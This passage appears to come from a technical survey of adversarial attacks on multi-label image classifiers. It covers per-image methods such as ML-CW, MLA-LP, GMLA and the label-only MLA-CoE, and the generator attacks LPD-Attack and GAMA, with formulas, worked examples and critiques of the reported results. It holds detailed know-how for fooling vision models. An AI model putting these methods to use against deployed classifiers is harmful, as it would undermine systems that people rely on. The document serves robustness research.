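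An attacker cannot train a target-conditioned generator on every combination of labels a multi-label classifier can output, because there are too many. The generator would have to accept a set of labels as input and work for sets that were not in its training data.

The feature losses of TAP and BIA give an attacker no control over which labels change. They disturb the features of everything in the picture, which suits an attacker who wants every label wrong. To flip only the labels in a target set Ω, the attacker has to add the classifier's outputs back to the loss.

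## Attacks computed one image at a time, from 2018

Researchers learned much of what attacking a multi-label classifier involves by perturbing one image at a time, before anyone trained a generator to do it. In a per-image attack, the attacker can write the goal as explicit constraints, one for each label, and soon see which constraints conflict.

### One constraint per label

Song and colleagues start from their two sets of labels, A to flip and B to hold. Let y_c be +1 if label c applies to the picture and −1 if it doesn't, so that y_c · z_c is positive when the classifier is right about label c. The attacker then has to solve:

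minimise ‖δ‖
subject to y_a · z_a(x + δ) ≤ 0 for every label a in A
and y_b · z_b(x + δ) ≥ 0 for every label b in B

The logits depend on the pixels in a complicated way, so the attacker has to approximate. Song and colleagues adapted two single-label attacks. ML-CW, based on Carlini and Wagner's method, turns the constraints into penalties and minimises

‖δ‖ + λ [ Σ_{a∈A} max(0, y_a z_a(x + δ)) + Σ_{b∈B} max(0, −y_b z_b(x + δ)) ]

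by gradient descent. A label adds nothing to the sum once it is on the side the attacker wants. The number λ sets how much the constraints matter compared with the size of the perturbation. The attack tries ten values of λ, with up to 1,000 steps each, and keeps the perturbation that satisfies the most constraints.

ML-DeepFool treats each label's output as a linear function of the pixels near the current picture. The constraints then take the form Pᵀδ ≤ q, where each column of P is one label's gradient, with its sign set by the constraint, and q holds the distances to the thresholds. The attack takes the step

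δ = P (PᵀP)⁻¹ q

and repeats this from the new picture, up to 20 times. The formula gives the smallest δ for which Pᵀδ equals q exactly. As written, it therefore drags every label in B to its threshold too, although those labels only had to stay on their own side. That probably accounts for some of the large perturbations the method produces.

For systems that rank labels, Song and colleagues replace the thresholds with an order. Labels that should end up absent must score lowest, labels that should end up present must score highest, and labels in neither set must score in between. Their Rank I attack penalises violations of this order. It fails if, for example, the classifier gives three labels scores of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.99, and the attacker wants to remove the one at 0.98. The order is already correct, so the loss is zero and the attack never starts. Rank II also requires removed labels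 to score below those that were absent all along, and added labels to score above those that were already present.

The attacks target an Inception-v3 network retrained with sigmoid outputs. In the mixed task, the attacker must remove one label, add another and leave the other 18 unchanged. In the extreme task, the attacker must flip all 20 labels. The table gives results for Pascal VOC 2007 and measures perturbation size as the root-mean-square change in pixel values on a 0 to 255 scale.

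| Attack | Size, mixed | Targets missed, mixed | Held labels changed | Size, extreme | Targets missed, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 5.9 | 90.5% | 0.6% | 9.8 | 94.3% |
| ML-DeepFool | 11.1 | 71.5% | 0.8% | 19.2 | 91.6% |
| ML-CW | 2.4 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 9.2 | 55.1% |
| Rank I | 3.2 | 19.0% | 4.2% | 3.9 | 84.5% |
| Rank II | 5.2 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 6.3 | 87.6% |

With ML-CW and Rank II, an attacker can add and remove labels in the same picture while leaving nearly all the others unchanged. Flipping every label is much harder, though how much harder depends on the classifier. On VOC 2012, which has the same 20 labels, ML-CW missed only 5.2% of targets in this extreme task.

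When the only goal was to remove "person", ML-CW failed on 7 of 100 pictures, Rank I on 98 and Rank II on none. Rank II failed on 15 when the goal was to add "sheep". This method can push a label to the top of the ranking while every score stays below 0.5. When ML-CW succeeds, the scores of the flipped labels end up close to 0.5 because its penalty drops to zero at the threshold. A slight change to the picture or the classifier could then flip them back.

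### The linear-programming attack

In 2020 Nan Zhou and colleagues kept the linear approximation but solved the constraints as inequalities. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models*, restate the method, known as MLA-LP. Let L_c be the loss of label c measured against the value the attacker wants, and T_c the same loss when the label is exactly at its threshold. The attacker solves:

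minimise t
subject to −t ≤ δ_i ≤ t for every pixel value i
and ∇L_c(x) · δ ≤ T_c − L_c(x) for every label c

The variable t is the largest change to any pixel value, so this attack minimises the ℓ∞ size directly. Every constraint is linear, so a standard solver can handle the problem, though it is large. A 448 by 448 pixel colour image has 602,112 values, each of them an unknown.

In *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget*, Erwin van Thiel used these attacks to try to flip all 80 labels of MS-COCO. ML-CW flipped 76.6 on average but left visible marks, with its largest pixel change averaging 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 82 levels out of 255. By the same measure, MLA-LP's change was only 0.044, but it flipped just 12.0 labels. ML-DeepFool flipped 8.6 and changed some pixels by almost the full range. An ordinary iterative gradient attack with the same perturbation budget as MLA-LP flipped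 46.5. The linear approximation evidently becomes inaccurate when an attack has to change the scores of many labels by a large amount.

### Why holding a label can undo the attack

Attacking one label also changes a trained network's confidence in other labels. Van Thiel measured these changes for every other label, attacking one label at a time and averaging over 100 images. The resulting pattern looked much like the table of which labels occur together in the training data. Images from another dataset gave a similar pattern, so an attacker can recover these label correlations from the network without the training set.

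A small example shows the problem this causes. Suppose the earlier picture, with a logit of 3 for "person" and 2 for "bicycle", has only two pixel values, and the logits are linear in them. The gradient of the person logit is (1, 0) and that of the bicycle logit is (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.8. The attacker wants to remove "person" and keep "bicycle".

The attacker moves directly against the person gradient and brings "person" to its threshold with the perturbation (−3, 0). This also lowers the bicycle logit by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, to −0.4, so "bicycle" disappears before "person" does.

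The obvious remedy is to add a second loss term that rewards a high bicycle logit. With equal weights, the two terms pull along (−1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), whose cosine is −0.8, so they largely cancel. A step along their sum, (−0.2, 0.6), lowers "person" by 0.2 instead of 1, so "person" takes 15 steps to reach its threshold. Each step also raises "bicycle" by 0.2, which is of no use to the attacker.

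The attacker can do better by removing from the direct step the part that lies along the bicycle gradient:

(−1, 0) + 0.8 · (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.36, 0.48)

This direction leaves the bicycle logit unchanged. An inequality constraint like those in MLA-LP allows an even smaller perturbation, because it lets the logit fall to its threshold but not below it.

| Approach | Perturbation | Largest change | Person logit | Bicycle logit |
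|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack "person" only | (−3, 0) | 3 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Add a term that holds "bicycle" | (−3, 9) | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Project out the bicycle gradient | (−3, 4) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Require a bicycle logit of at least 0 | (−3, 0.67) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The inequality leaves no margin, so in a real network a small error in the linear approximation could still remove "bicycle". If the two gradients pointed in the same direction, any perturbation that brought "person" to its threshold would take "bicycle" to −1, and no method could remove "person" without also removing "bicycle".

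Binary cross-entropy can make the conflict worse. An attacker who maximises it for "person" and minimises it for "bicycle" weights the two gradients by 0.05 and 0.12, as in the earlier table of gradients. The combined direction is about (0.05, 0.07), which raises the person logit instead of lowering it. This would continue until the classifier was about as confident in "bicycle" as in "person".

### Consistent targets and a restricted direction

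The same conflict appears in real classifiers. Mahmood and Elhamifar, in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (2024), measured it in a 9,600-label classifier on OpenImages. When they added a loss to keep the other labels unchanged, its gradient mostly opposed the gradient of the loss on the target labels. They suspect that the classifier had learned spurious correlations between labels.

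Their attack, GMLA, projects out the conflicting part, as in the third row of the table above. It maximises the loss on the labels to be changed while requiring the total loss on all other labels to stay the same. If g is the gradient of that other loss, the requirement is approximately g · δ = 0. The attack builds the projection matrix

P = I − g gᵀ / ‖g‖²

and takes steps of the form

δ = ε · P s / ‖P s‖∞

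where s holds the signs of the gradient of the target loss. The projection fixes only the sum of the losses on the other labels. One of them can still lose confidence if another gains it, which may be why some labels flip anyway.

GMLA also enlarges the target set. If an attacker removes "vehicle" but the classifier still reports "car", the contradiction could reveal the attack. Mahmood and Elhamifar therefore arrange the labels in a hierarchy, using the lexical database WordNet for Pascal VOC and NUS-WIDE. Adding general terms such as "vehicle" increases the number of Pascal VOC labels from 20 to 35. A consistent output must include at least one child of every parent it reports. Starting from each target, the algorithm searches down the hierarchy and then up, adding any other labels that have to change. Removing "car" forces the attacker to remove "vehicle" as well, unless the classifier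 also detects another vehicle, such as a bicycle.

The next table gives their results for one target label and ML-GCN, a classifier that explicitly models relations between labels. The budget is 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 2.5 levels out of 255. The consistent fooling rate counts an attack as successful only if the output also obeys the hierarchy. The non-target flip rate here covers only labels outside the enlarged set.

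| Attack | VOC: fooling | VOC: consistent | VOC: non-target flips | NUS-WIDE: fooling | NUS-WIDE: consistent | NUS-WIDE: non-target flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target loss only | 100% | 75.5% | 4.9% | 99.7% | 43.5% | 1.5% |
| Target loss plus holding loss | 99.9% | 68.9% | 3.0% | 96.4% | 27.4% | 0.4% |
| MLA-LP | 56.1% | 6.7% | 0.1% | 19.3% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| GMLA | 100% | 99.4% | 2.7% | 99.2% | 95.8% | 0.5% |

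GMLA's lead in consistency is weak evidence that the projection helps, because the other attacks targeted only the original label. The effect on unrelated labels is also not negligible, since a flip rate of 2.7% across 35 labels means nearly one flip per image on average.

The case for the projection is stronger where the holding loss fails. On NUS-WIDE, against another classifier, ML-Decoder, the attack with a holding loss succeeded on 73.6% of pictures and GMLA succeeded on 95.1%, with almost the same non-target flip rate (1.0% and 1.1%). With five targets on OpenImages, the attack without any holding loss flipped 0.87% of unrelated labels, or about 84 per picture, while GMLA flipped 0.06%, or about six. The attack with a holding loss flipped practically none, but it rarely succeeded in this setting.

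Mahmood and Elhamifar attribute MLA-LP's low fooling rates to linear programmes that have no solution. Because there are far more pixel values than labels, a programme can lack a solution only if some label gradients are linearly dependent or something else limits the perturbation. That limit may have been the budget of 0.01, which is less than a quarter of what MLA-LP used in van Thiel's harder test.

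### Switching on every label

Most selective attacks remove labels. Liu and colleagues instead tested how many labels an attacker can make a classifier report at once, with goals ranging from two labels to the full list. They ran nine per-image attacks against ML-GCN and ML-LIW (a version of Song and colleagues' Inception-v3 network), using images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

The table shows how often three of the attacks made the classifier report every label. PGD (projected gradient descent) takes repeated small steps along the sign of the gradient, and MI-FGSM does the same with momentum.

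| Classifier and dataset | Labels | PGD | MI-FGSM | ML-CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-GCN, VOC 2007 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| ML-GCN, MS-COCO | 80 | 68.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| ML-GCN, NUS-WIDE | 81 | 0% | 83.2% | 99.2% |
| ML-LIW, VOC 2007 | 20 | 0% | 1.4% | 44.8% |
| ML-LIW, MS-COCO | 80 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A perturbed picture of one or two objects can make ML-GCN report all 80 MS-COCO labels. Against ML-LIW on the same dataset, ML-CW reached 65 labels on every picture but 80 on none, which suggests that the attack could not produce a few of the labels. Against ML-GCN on VOC 2007, MLA-LP reached two labels on 67% of pictures, but its success rate was close to zero when the goal was five.

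These attacks did not share a perturbation budget. MI-FGSM and PGD both took up to 40 steps, but MI-FGSM's steps were five times as long, so some of its advantage may come from larger perturbations. The results show what an attacker who can see the classifier's weights can do, but they are not a sound basis for ranking the methods.

### Giving up on difficult labels

An attacker who targets every label with a small budget can waste most of it. In one of van Thiel's examples, the attack raised the confidence of most of the 80 labels, but 14 of them stopped between 0.4 and 0.5 and so did not flip.

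The loss function is partly responsible. If the attacker minimises binary cross-entropy towards the flipped labels, the gradient on each logit z has magnitude |σ(z) − t|, where t is the value the attacker wants. For an absent label, this is 0.88 at a logit of −2 but only 0.62 at −0.5, which is much closer to flipping. A loss that is linear in the probability has a gradient of magnitude σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) instead, which is 0.10 and 0.24 for the same logits, so the label closer to flipping gets the larger gradient. Van Thiel's SLAM attack mixes the two losses and gives the linear one more weight when the budget is small. A companion method, CLASS, applies binary cross-entropy only to a chosen subset of labels.

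CLASS produced the largest relative gain, from 4.3 flipped labels to 10.0 on MS-COCO, but at a budget of 0.001. That is a quarter of one level on the 0 to 255 scale, so saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit format would erase the perturbation. SLAM's gains on NUS-WIDE are more useful. With a budget of about six levels, it raised the number of flipped labels from 11.3 to 18.0 against Query2Label, a transformer-based classifier. Choosing the subset by the measured correlations clearly helped with only one of the classifiers. For the rest, picking the labels nearest their thresholds was enough.

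Su and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for their top-k attacks. One of their examples is a picture of a person, a motorbike and a boat. An attack that weighted all three labels equally left their scores at 0.62, 0.55 and 0.38, which removed only "boat". When they cut the weight on "person" to a tenth, the scores became 0.87, 0.39 and 0.37, which removed both "motorbike" and "boat".

Their method makes this adjustment automatically. Each constraint gets a slack variable ζ_j, the amount by which the attack may violate it. For the 0.5 threshold, the constraint on a true label becomes σ(z_j) ≤ 0.5 + ζ_j, and the attack minimises the squared slacks. After each step it sets the weight of constraint j to

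w_j = 1 / max(ζ_j / κ, 1)

Constraints with slack above κ receive less weight. While the overall objective keeps improving, κ grows by 1% per step, so the difficult labels gradually regain weight. When the objective gets worse, κ shrinks.

They also argue for a finer measure of failure. Let Y be the true labels and T_k the top k after the attack:

failure = |Y ∩ T_k| / min(|Y|, k)

The new measure gives 1/3 to an attack that leaves one of three true labels in the top three, and 2/3 to one that leaves two. The older all-or-nothing formula gives both the same score. By the paper's printed formulas, the success rate based on the new measure can never exceed the older one, yet it does in nearly every row of the untargeted results. Those results better fit the paper's verbal description, in which the older rate counts only complete successes.

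On VOC 2012, their attack succeeded completely on 97.1% of pictures for the top three labels, compared with 95.5% for TkML-AP, an earlier top-k attack, and 19.8% for ML-CW. ML-CW ran for only 300 steps here instead of up to 10,000, and it optimizes for thresholds rather than ranks. Two generators, *GAMA* and the patch-difference attack, reached 91.3% and 89.9% with larger perturbations. Neither was designed to empty the top k with the smallest Euclidean change, so a per-image attack built for that goal should do better. Choosing the new labels is harder. When the goal was to put the ten least likely labels in the top ten, the success rate on VOC 2012 was 37.5%.

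### Attacks that see only the labels

All the attacks so far need the classifier's gradients. In a label-only attack, the attacker can submit pictures and see which labels come back, without scores or weights. Chen, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *MLA-CoE*, published one that hides a single label and keeps every other label unchanged. It works in three stages:

1. Find any altered picture that gives the right output. The attacker trains an object detector on other data with the same labels, uses it to locate the object and blurs that region. If this also removes other labels, the attacker restores their regions. If it still fails, the attacker blurs the whole picture and pastes in patches that bring back the labels to keep. A binary search then moves the result as close to the original as the output allows.
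2. Discard what isn't needed. The attack divides the altered pixel values into 1,000 groups and resets about three quarters of the values in each group to the original. It keeps each reset only if the classifier still returns the right labels.
3. Shrink the rest. The attack splits the remaining changes into 50 groups and improves each with differential evolution, a search method that combines candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. A candidate's score is the Euclidean size of the whole perturbation, or infinity if any label is wrong.

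The attack thus spends most of its queries finding how little of a successful blur it needs. The table gives success rates on 100 pictures per dataset, with at most 10,000 queries each. ML-BA is a multi-label version of an older label-only attack that moves along the classifier's decision boundary, and ML-LBA is a stronger method from the same researchers.

| Victim | MLA-CoE | ML-LBA | ML-BA |
|---|---|---|---|
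| ML-GCN, VOC 2007 | 81% | 41% | 22% |
| ML-GCN, VOC 2012 | 91% | 51% | 35% |
| ML-LIW, VOC 2007 | 66% | 33% | 14% |
| ML-LIW, VOC 2012 | 73% | 30% | 21% |

The differences between methods are too large to be chance, even with 100 pictures. But the perturbations differ from those that generators produce. Chen and colleagues limit the Euclidean size to the equivalent of changing every pixel value by 5% of the range, and the attack concentrates its changes in a small area. On VOC 2007 with ML-GCN, the largest change to a single value averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 13 times the usual generator limit of 10 levels. The attacker also needs training data for the detector, so the attack uses slightly more information than the labels.

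### Cost per image

Generators for multi-label classifiers have not been shown to match several of these results. Per-image attacks have removed one label and added another while keeping 18 others unchanged, made a classifier report all 80 labels, kept the output consistent with a hierarchy of labels, and hidden a label using only the classifier's yes-or-no outputs. This flexibility requires a separate computation for every image.

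| Attack | Work for each picture |
|---|---|
| PGD and MI-FGSM, as Liu and colleagues ran them | up to 40 gradient steps |
| Self-paced weighting (Su and colleagues) | up to 300 gradient steps |
| ML-CW, Rank I and Rank II | up to 10,000 gradient steps |
| ML-DeepFool | up to 20 steps, each needing a gradient for every label |
| MLA-LP | a gradient for every label and a linear programme at each step |
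| MLA-CoE | up to 10,000 queries, no gradients |

MLA-LP took so much computation that Liu and colleagues tested it on 200 pictures per dataset instead of 1,000. Mahmood and Elhamifar could not get it to converge on OpenImages. Zhang and colleagues trained a BIA generator with as many backward passes as ML-CW uses on 120 pictures at its maximum of 10,000 steps, or as the 300-step attack uses on 4,000 pictures.

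## Learning from differences between image patches: LPD-Attack, 2022

In September 2022, Aich and colleagues released LPD-Attack (short for "local patch difference"), an input-conditioned generator trained on pictures with several objects, using multi-label classifiers as surrogates. Like TAP, it disturbs the surrogate's middle-layer features, but it also compares those features location by location. Aich and colleagues reason that to make a classifier miss an object, an attacker should make every patch of that object look like something else. A picture with several objects provides many alternatives, since the features of a bicycle tyre differ from those of a person's head.

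The paper also argues that older generators would need a mask outlining each object to attack such pictures. Its own experiments contradict this, because they run GAP, CDA and TAP on the same pictures without masks.

### Two losses on four layers

A middle layer of a convolutional network outputs a grid. Each position in the grid holds a list of activations, one per channel, that depends on one region of the image. Here "patch" means this list, not a square cut out of the image. In deeper layers, each patch depends on a larger region.

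The attacker runs the clean picture x and the perturbed picture x′ through the surrogate and reads the features from four middle layers. The first loss is global:

L_global = (1/K) Σ_ℓ MSE( f_ℓ(x), f_ℓ(x′) )

K is the number of layers and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two sets of activations. This is essentially TAP's loss, averaged over several layers.

For the second loss, the attacker picks a position in each layer. Let a be the perturbed picture's features at that position, b₀ the clean picture's features at the same position, and b₁ to b_R the clean features at R other positions. Then

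L_patch = −(1/K) Σ_ℓ log [ exp(a·b₀/τ) / ( exp(a·b₀/τ) + Σ_r exp(a·b_r/τ) ) ]

The fraction is a softmax over R + 1 candidates. It is close to 1 when the perturbed patch resembles the clean patch at its own position, and close to 0 when it resembles a clean patch from somewhere else. The temperature τ, set to 0.07, magnifies the differences between similarities.

In an untargeted attack the generator maximises L_global + L_patch. (The printed training algorithm subtracts the gradient of this sum, which would lower it and teach the generator to leave pictures alone. An attacker who uses an ordinary minimiser has to flip the sign first.)

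In *Contrastive Learning for Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation* (2020), Park, Efros and colleagues used the same kind of patch loss for the opposite purpose. They minimised it while training a network to turn photographs of horses into photographs of zebras, so that a zebra's leg would still match the horse's leg at the same place. They also scaled every feature vector to length 1, which makes a·b the cosine similarity. The LPD-Attack formula doesn't show this scaling, but without it a temperature of 0.07 could produce very large exponents.

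### One patch, before and after

Suppose a picture shows a person with a bicycle, and the chosen position is on the person's head. The attacker compares it with two other clean patches, one on a tyre and one in the background. The cosines below are invented.

| Clean patch | Cosine before | exp(cosine / 0.07) | Cosine after | exp(cosine / 0.07) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head (same place) | 1.0 | 1,600,000 | 0.2 | 17 |
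| Tyre | 0.3 | 73 | 0.6 | 5,279 |
| Background | 0.1 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 |

Before the attack, the perturbed patch is identical to the clean one, so the fraction is 0.99995 and the loss is 0.00005. After the attack, the fraction falls to 17 / 5,300, or about 0.003, and the loss rises to 5.7. The features at the head's position now resemble a tyre's more than a head's.

Most of that increase comes late. If the attack had only lowered the first cosine from 1.0 to 0.7, with the other two unchanged, the loss would be 0.0035, which would still give the generator little guidance. With 128 other patches, all as similar to the head as the tyre was at first, the loss at a cosine of 0.7 would already be 0.35. This may be one reason why the attack works better with many patches. The global loss has no such flat stretch once the features have begun to move, so it probably provides more of the generator's guidance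 early in training.

### Results in four settings

Aich and colleagues trained generators on Pascal VOC and on MS-COCO with a perturbation budget of 10. Training for 20 epochs on two graphics cards took one hour for VOC and ten for MS-COCO. They tested the generators in the four settings described earlier, from white-box to extreme black-box.

The table gives the mean scores after the attack, so a lower score means a stronger attack. The first three rows are Hamming scores and the rest are ordinary accuracies. Without an attack, the multi-label classifiers score about 83% on VOC and 67% on MS-COCO, and the ImageNet classifiers average 73.8%.

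| Setting | Victims | VOC training: TAP | VOC training: LPD-Attack | COCO training: TAP | COCO training: LPD-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The surrogate itself | 53.73 | 52.69 | 34.31 | 34.91 |
| 2 | Other classifiers, same dataset | 55.32 | 54.37 | 37.08 | 36.97 |
| 3 | Multi-label classifiers for the other dataset | 39.79 | 38.69 | 51.84 | 52.06 |
| 4 | Small pictures (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10, SVHN) | 83.13 | 70.72 | 70.40 | 65.53 |
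| 4 | Birds, cars and aircraft | 88.61 | 73.72 | 74.88 | 63.39 |
| 4 | ImageNet | 69.91 | 45.12 | 42.37 | 27.51 |

The patch loss makes little difference against multi-label classifiers. LPD-Attack leads TAP by about one point after training on VOC, but TAP is slightly ahead in two of the three settings after training on MS-COCO. Although LPD-Attack was designed for scenes with many labels, its lead is largest against single-label classifiers, reaching almost 25 points on ImageNet. GAP and CDA barely affect the ImageNet classifiers, leaving them at 73.05% and 72.33% after training on VOC.

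On VOC, GAP lowers ResNet-152's score from 83% to almost the same level with each surrogate: 58.78% with ResNet-152 itself, 58.88% with VGG19 and 58.83% with DenseNet-169. A white-box attack should do much better than a transferred one, so much of the drop may have nothing to do with what the generator learned. This may help to explain the small differences in the VOC scores. One possible cause is that Aich and colleagues clamp every perturbed image to values between 0 and 1, for all the attacks, to improve transfer. If the images were still normalised (shifted so that the average pixel value is zero) at that point, clamping would erase all the darker-than-average detail.

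The large lead on ImageNet in setting 4 may also depend on the choice of surrogate. The paper describes all its averages as covering three surrogates, but the single-label averages exactly match the results for one, ResNet-152 for VOC training and DenseNet-169 for MS-COCO. Both choices favour LPD-Attack in the multi-label comparisons. After training on MS-COCO, it beats TAP on all six multi-label victims with DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, but loses all twelve comparisons with ResNet-152 or VGG19. After training on VOC, it wins every multi-label comparison with ResNet-152 and loses most of those with VGG19.

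LPD-Attack's lead over TAP also depends on the victim model. After MS-COCO training, LPD-Attack reduces the average accuracy of the ResNet-50 classifiers for birds, cars and aircraft to 49.2%, compared with 72.5% for TAP. On SENet-154, another convolutional network, both attacks leave accuracy at about 77%, so the 11-point lead in the table comes entirely from the ResNet-50 classifiers. The lead is more consistent on ImageNet, where LPD-Attack beats TAP on all six victims after either kind of training.

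*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* lists TAP and CDA as the most successful generator attacks on standard convolutional networks. TAP's weak result here, 69.91%, is for a generator trained on VOC against a VOC classifier. That figure is uncertain, since Aich and colleagues report 43.58% for the same test in *GAMA*.

### Patches, layers and the "person" test

Aich and colleagues tried different numbers of comparison patches and got the best results with 256, though they used 128 to save training time. Using four layers worked better than using fewer. They present this as an advantage over TAP, which needs a search for the best single layer. An attacker using LPD-Attack still has to choose the four layers, but one mediocre choice should matter less.

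The LPD-Attack paper also reports results for a generator trained with each loss separately, and the combination worked best. But this comparison covers only VOC and MS-COCO classifiers, where the whole lead over TAP is about a point. LPD-Attack differs from TAP both in using four layers and in comparing patches, and either could be responsible for the 25-point lead on ImageNet. Separating their effects would require training a generator on the four-layer global loss alone and testing it against the ImageNet classifiers.

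For a targeted attack, the global loss becomes binary cross-entropy towards the chosen label, and the generator minimises the sum of this loss and the patch loss. Taken literally, this objective works against the attack, because minimising the patch loss pulls each perturbed patch back towards its clean version.

The one targeted experiment used DenseNet-169 as both surrogate and victim, with a larger budget of 16. The attacker wanted the classifier to label every picture "person". GAP scored 34.58%, CDA 34.86% and LPD-Attack 35.00%, where higher is better, so the patch loss gave no real advantage. There is no score for unattacked pictures, and many of them contain people, so part of the 35% may have needed no attack.

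### Does the attack need several objects?

Aich and colleagues credit the better transfer to comparing local patches, which they say is possible because the objects in an image differ. But the loss uses no labels or object boundaries, and they acknowledge that several patches may belong to one object and that one patch may contain parts of several. The loss requires only that the other patches differ from the one under attack. A picture of a single horse meets that condition, since its legs, its head and the grass behind it all look different, and Park and colleagues trained on such pictures.

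The two training sets allow a rough check because they differ greatly in how crowded their pictures are. *Microsoft COCO* (2014), which introduced that dataset, reports an average of 3.5 categories and 7.7 objects per picture, with only 10% of pictures showing a single category, compared with more than 60% in Pascal VOC. *A Survey of Deep Learning-based Object Detection* (2019) gives VOC averages of 1.4 categories and 2.3 objects. So most of the VOC pictures that LPD-Attack learned from showed only one kind of object.

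If the patch loss depended on having several objects, its lead over TAP should be larger after training on MS-COCO. Yet the lead is smaller in every row of the results:

| Victims | Lead over TAP, VOC training | Lead over TAP, COCO training |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate itself | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Other classifiers, same dataset | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Classifiers for the other dataset | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Small pictures | 12.4 | 4.9 |
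| Birds, cars and aircraft | 14.9 | 11.5 |
| ImageNet | 24.8 | 14.9 |

This comparison is confounded because MS-COCO has many more pictures, the single-label rows use different surrogates, and TAP improves so much with MS-COCO training that LPD-Attack has less room to beat it. The ImageNet leads are proportionally equal, since accuracy under LPD-Attack is about 65% of accuracy under TAP in both cases. The lead doesn't grow with the number of objects by either measure. Crowded pictures may still help an attacker in general, since both attacks transfer far better to ImageNet after training on MS-COCO, but the larger dataset or the change of surrogate could equally explain that.

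Strong transfer also doesn't require training images with many objects. Nakka and Salzmann trained TAP generators on comics and on paintings, and these fooled unseen ImageNet networks on an average of 88.6% and 85.0% of images, respectively, close to the 86.8% from training on ImageNet. However, their surrogates were ImageNet classifiers, so these generators didn't have to transfer between tasks, unlike LPD-Attack's.

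Contrasting features doesn't require several objects either. Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *FACL-Attack*, describe LPD-Attack's approach as similar to theirs, but they train on ImageNet. They split each image into frequency bands of fine, medium and coarse detail. Their generator makes the clean and perturbed features differ in the medium band while keeping them alike in the other two. Their good results support the general idea, but they contrast frequency bands rather than patches, so the results don't show that patches from a single object would be enough.

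*NAT* (2025) suggests another reason why the patch loss might help. It found that TAP's generators disrupt a few neurons that respond to similar concepts and leave most others alone. A squared-distance loss allows this because changing one activation by 10 increases the loss as much as changing 100 activations by 1. The patch loss scales vectors to unit length, so it can't grow indefinitely in that way. The generator has to change the pattern of activations at whichever position the attacker samples, which could spread the damage over more of the picture and more of the network's features. BIA's cosine loss also ignores the overall size of the activations, and it compares whole feature maps rather than patches. It would have been a useful baseline, but Aich and colleagues compared LPD-Attack only with GAP, CDA and TAP.

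A direct test would be to train LPD-Attack twice against the same surrogate, once on images with one object and once on an equal number with several, but Aich and colleagues did not run one. Their results are consistent with an attack that benefits from varied patches, whether the patches come from two objects or from one object and its background.

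## Guiding the generator with text: GAMA and its successors, 2022 to 2026

LPD-Attack trains its generator using only the surrogate's features. GAMA (Generative Adversarial Multi-object scene Attacks), also from 2022, adds a second frozen network, CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with a text. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder turn a picture and a text into vectors that point in similar directions when the text describes the picture.

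Aich and colleagues chose CLIP because a short text can name several objects and so describe a whole scene. For each training picture, GAMA picks a text that describes it badly. The generator learns to move the surrogate's features away from the clean picture's features and towards the vector of that text. An attacker can't use the text to choose which labels change, because GAMA is untargeted and picks new texts throughout training.

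### Choosing a text that doesn't fit

Each text names two classes after a fixed opening, as in "a photo depicts cat and dog". The 20 labels of Pascal VOC give 20 × 20 = 400 such texts, and the 80 labels of MS-COCO give 6,400. Many of these describe scenes that never occur, so Aich and colleagues use a binary co-occurrence matrix to keep only the texts whose two classes appear together in at least one training picture. They run these texts once through CLIP's text encoder, which turns each into a vector of 512 numbers.

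GAMA points out that the attacker needs to know only the list of classes, not which classes are in which picture. That is true of the training loop, but building the co-occurrence matrix requires labelled pictures. GAMA takes its matrix from earlier work. It reports no results without the filter, so it is unclear how much the filter matters.

During training, CLIP's image encoder turns the clean picture into a vector v. The algorithm draws 16 texts at random from the list and keeps the one whose vector t has the lowest cosine similarity to v. On average, only about 6% of the list fits the picture worse than the chosen text. Because the draw is random, the same picture gets different texts at different times.

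### The three losses

Let h and h′ be the surrogate's features for the clean and perturbed pictures, taken from one middle layer, and K their number, which is 512. GAMA scales all four vectors to length 1 and minimises the sum of three losses:

L_surr = cos(h, h′)

L_img = −(1/K) ‖v − h′‖²

L_txt = (1/K) [ ‖h′ − t‖² + max(0, α − ‖h′ − h‖) ]

L_surr is BIA's loss. L_img pushes the perturbed features away from CLIP's vector for the clean picture. L_txt pulls them towards the vector of the wrong text and pushes them away from the clean features until the distance between the perturbed and clean features reaches the margin α = 1. For unit vectors, that distance corresponds to a cosine of 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees. Beyond that angle, only L_surr pushes the perturbed features further from the clean ones.

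The two terms that contain CLIP vectors simplify when they are added together:

‖h′ − t‖² − ‖v − h′‖² = 2 h′ · (v − t)

The generator can lower this by moving the perturbed features in the direction t − v. So apart from the margin, CLIP contributes only one direction in a 512-dimensional space for each picture.

The surrogate's features must be the same length as CLIP's vectors, so Aich and colleagues pick a layer with 512 outputs. This lets them skip TAP's search for the best layer, which they call very time-consuming and impractical. TAP's search covers about five layers, though, and training GAMA once on a single RTX 3090 graphics card takes about an hour on Pascal VOC and ten hours on MS-COCO. At that rate, a search would take about five hours on Pascal VOC and 50 on MS-COCO. More than one layer can also meet the 512-output requirement, since the last two of VGG19's five stages both have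 512 channels.

### One training step

Take the picture of a person with a bicycle again. One step goes as follows:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns the clean picture into v.
2. The algorithm draws 16 texts. "A photo depicts person and motorbike" might have a cosine of 0.24 with v and "a photo depicts cat and sofa" a cosine of 0.12. If 0.12 is the lowest, the text about the cat and the sofa supplies t.
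3. The generator produces an altered picture, and the projection step fits it to the budget.
4. The surrogate processes the clean and the altered picture, which gives h and h′.
5. The attacker adds up the three losses and updates the generator's weights.

CLIP supplies two constant vectors per image. The altered image never passes through CLIP, so the generator gets no information about how CLIP would respond to the perturbation.

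The next table works out the losses for invented cosines, early and late in training.

| Quantity | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
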